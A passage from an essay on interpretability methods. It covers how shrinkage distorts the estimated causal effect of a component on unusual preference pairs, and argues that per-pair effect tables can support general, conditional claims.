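
Noisier estimates move further towards the mean. B's effect never varies, so $\tau^2$ is zero and every estimate becomes 0.5, which is correct.

For C, shrinkage makes estimates worse on the pairs where accuracy matters most. C's effects have a variance of 4.75. If the errors have a variance of 4, the formula multiplies each estimate's distance from the mean by 0.54, so an estimate of 10 becomes 5.7. Over all 100 pairs, the expected squared error falls from 4 to about 2.2, but on the five pairs that C affects, it rises from 4 to about 20. Shrinkage therefore improves estimates for typical pairs by making unusual pairs look more typical, and a disputed score is likely to come from an unusual pair.

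Méloux and colleagues suggest using shrinkage to stabilize the averages behind a circuit, which is safer than applying it to single pairs. For single pairs, it makes more sense within a confirmed subgroup, where effects vary less. Shrinkage can't correct the bias of gradient methods. For one disputed pair, exact patching of a few suspected components is usually feasible and makes shrinkage unnecessary.

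### Can pair-by-pair results be general?

One might object that a table of effects on single pairs explains nothing, because scientists look for general statements and "C mattered on pairs 8, 17, 41, 66 and 90" is not one. Joshi and colleagues likewise warn that a result from a single run doesn't carry over to other inputs without a model of the mechanism.

The objection is not decisive, because researchers don't have to choose between the two. They can calculate the average from the effects on single pairs, but they can't recover those effects from the average. The effects on single pairs can also lead to better general statements. Pearce and Vandenbroucke describe an approach in epidemiology in which a cause is one part of a combination and produces disease only when the other parts are present. The statement "C matters when only the preferred answer cites a source" has this form. It covers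 pairs that nobody has tested, and it is more useful than "C has an average effect of 0.5" because it specifies where to expect the effect.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that detailed reporting can become a ritual, as do Lan and colleagues, who want guidelines to set minimal requirements and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. A researcher could fill in every row of the table for C and still have chosen a benchmark that nobody cares about. The rows with exceptions are often the most informative. In the invented follow-up, removing C failed to reverse 12 of the 60 preferences in which only the preferred answer cited a source. Those 12 pairs are the natural place to look for a backup component or for a condition that the rule leaves out.
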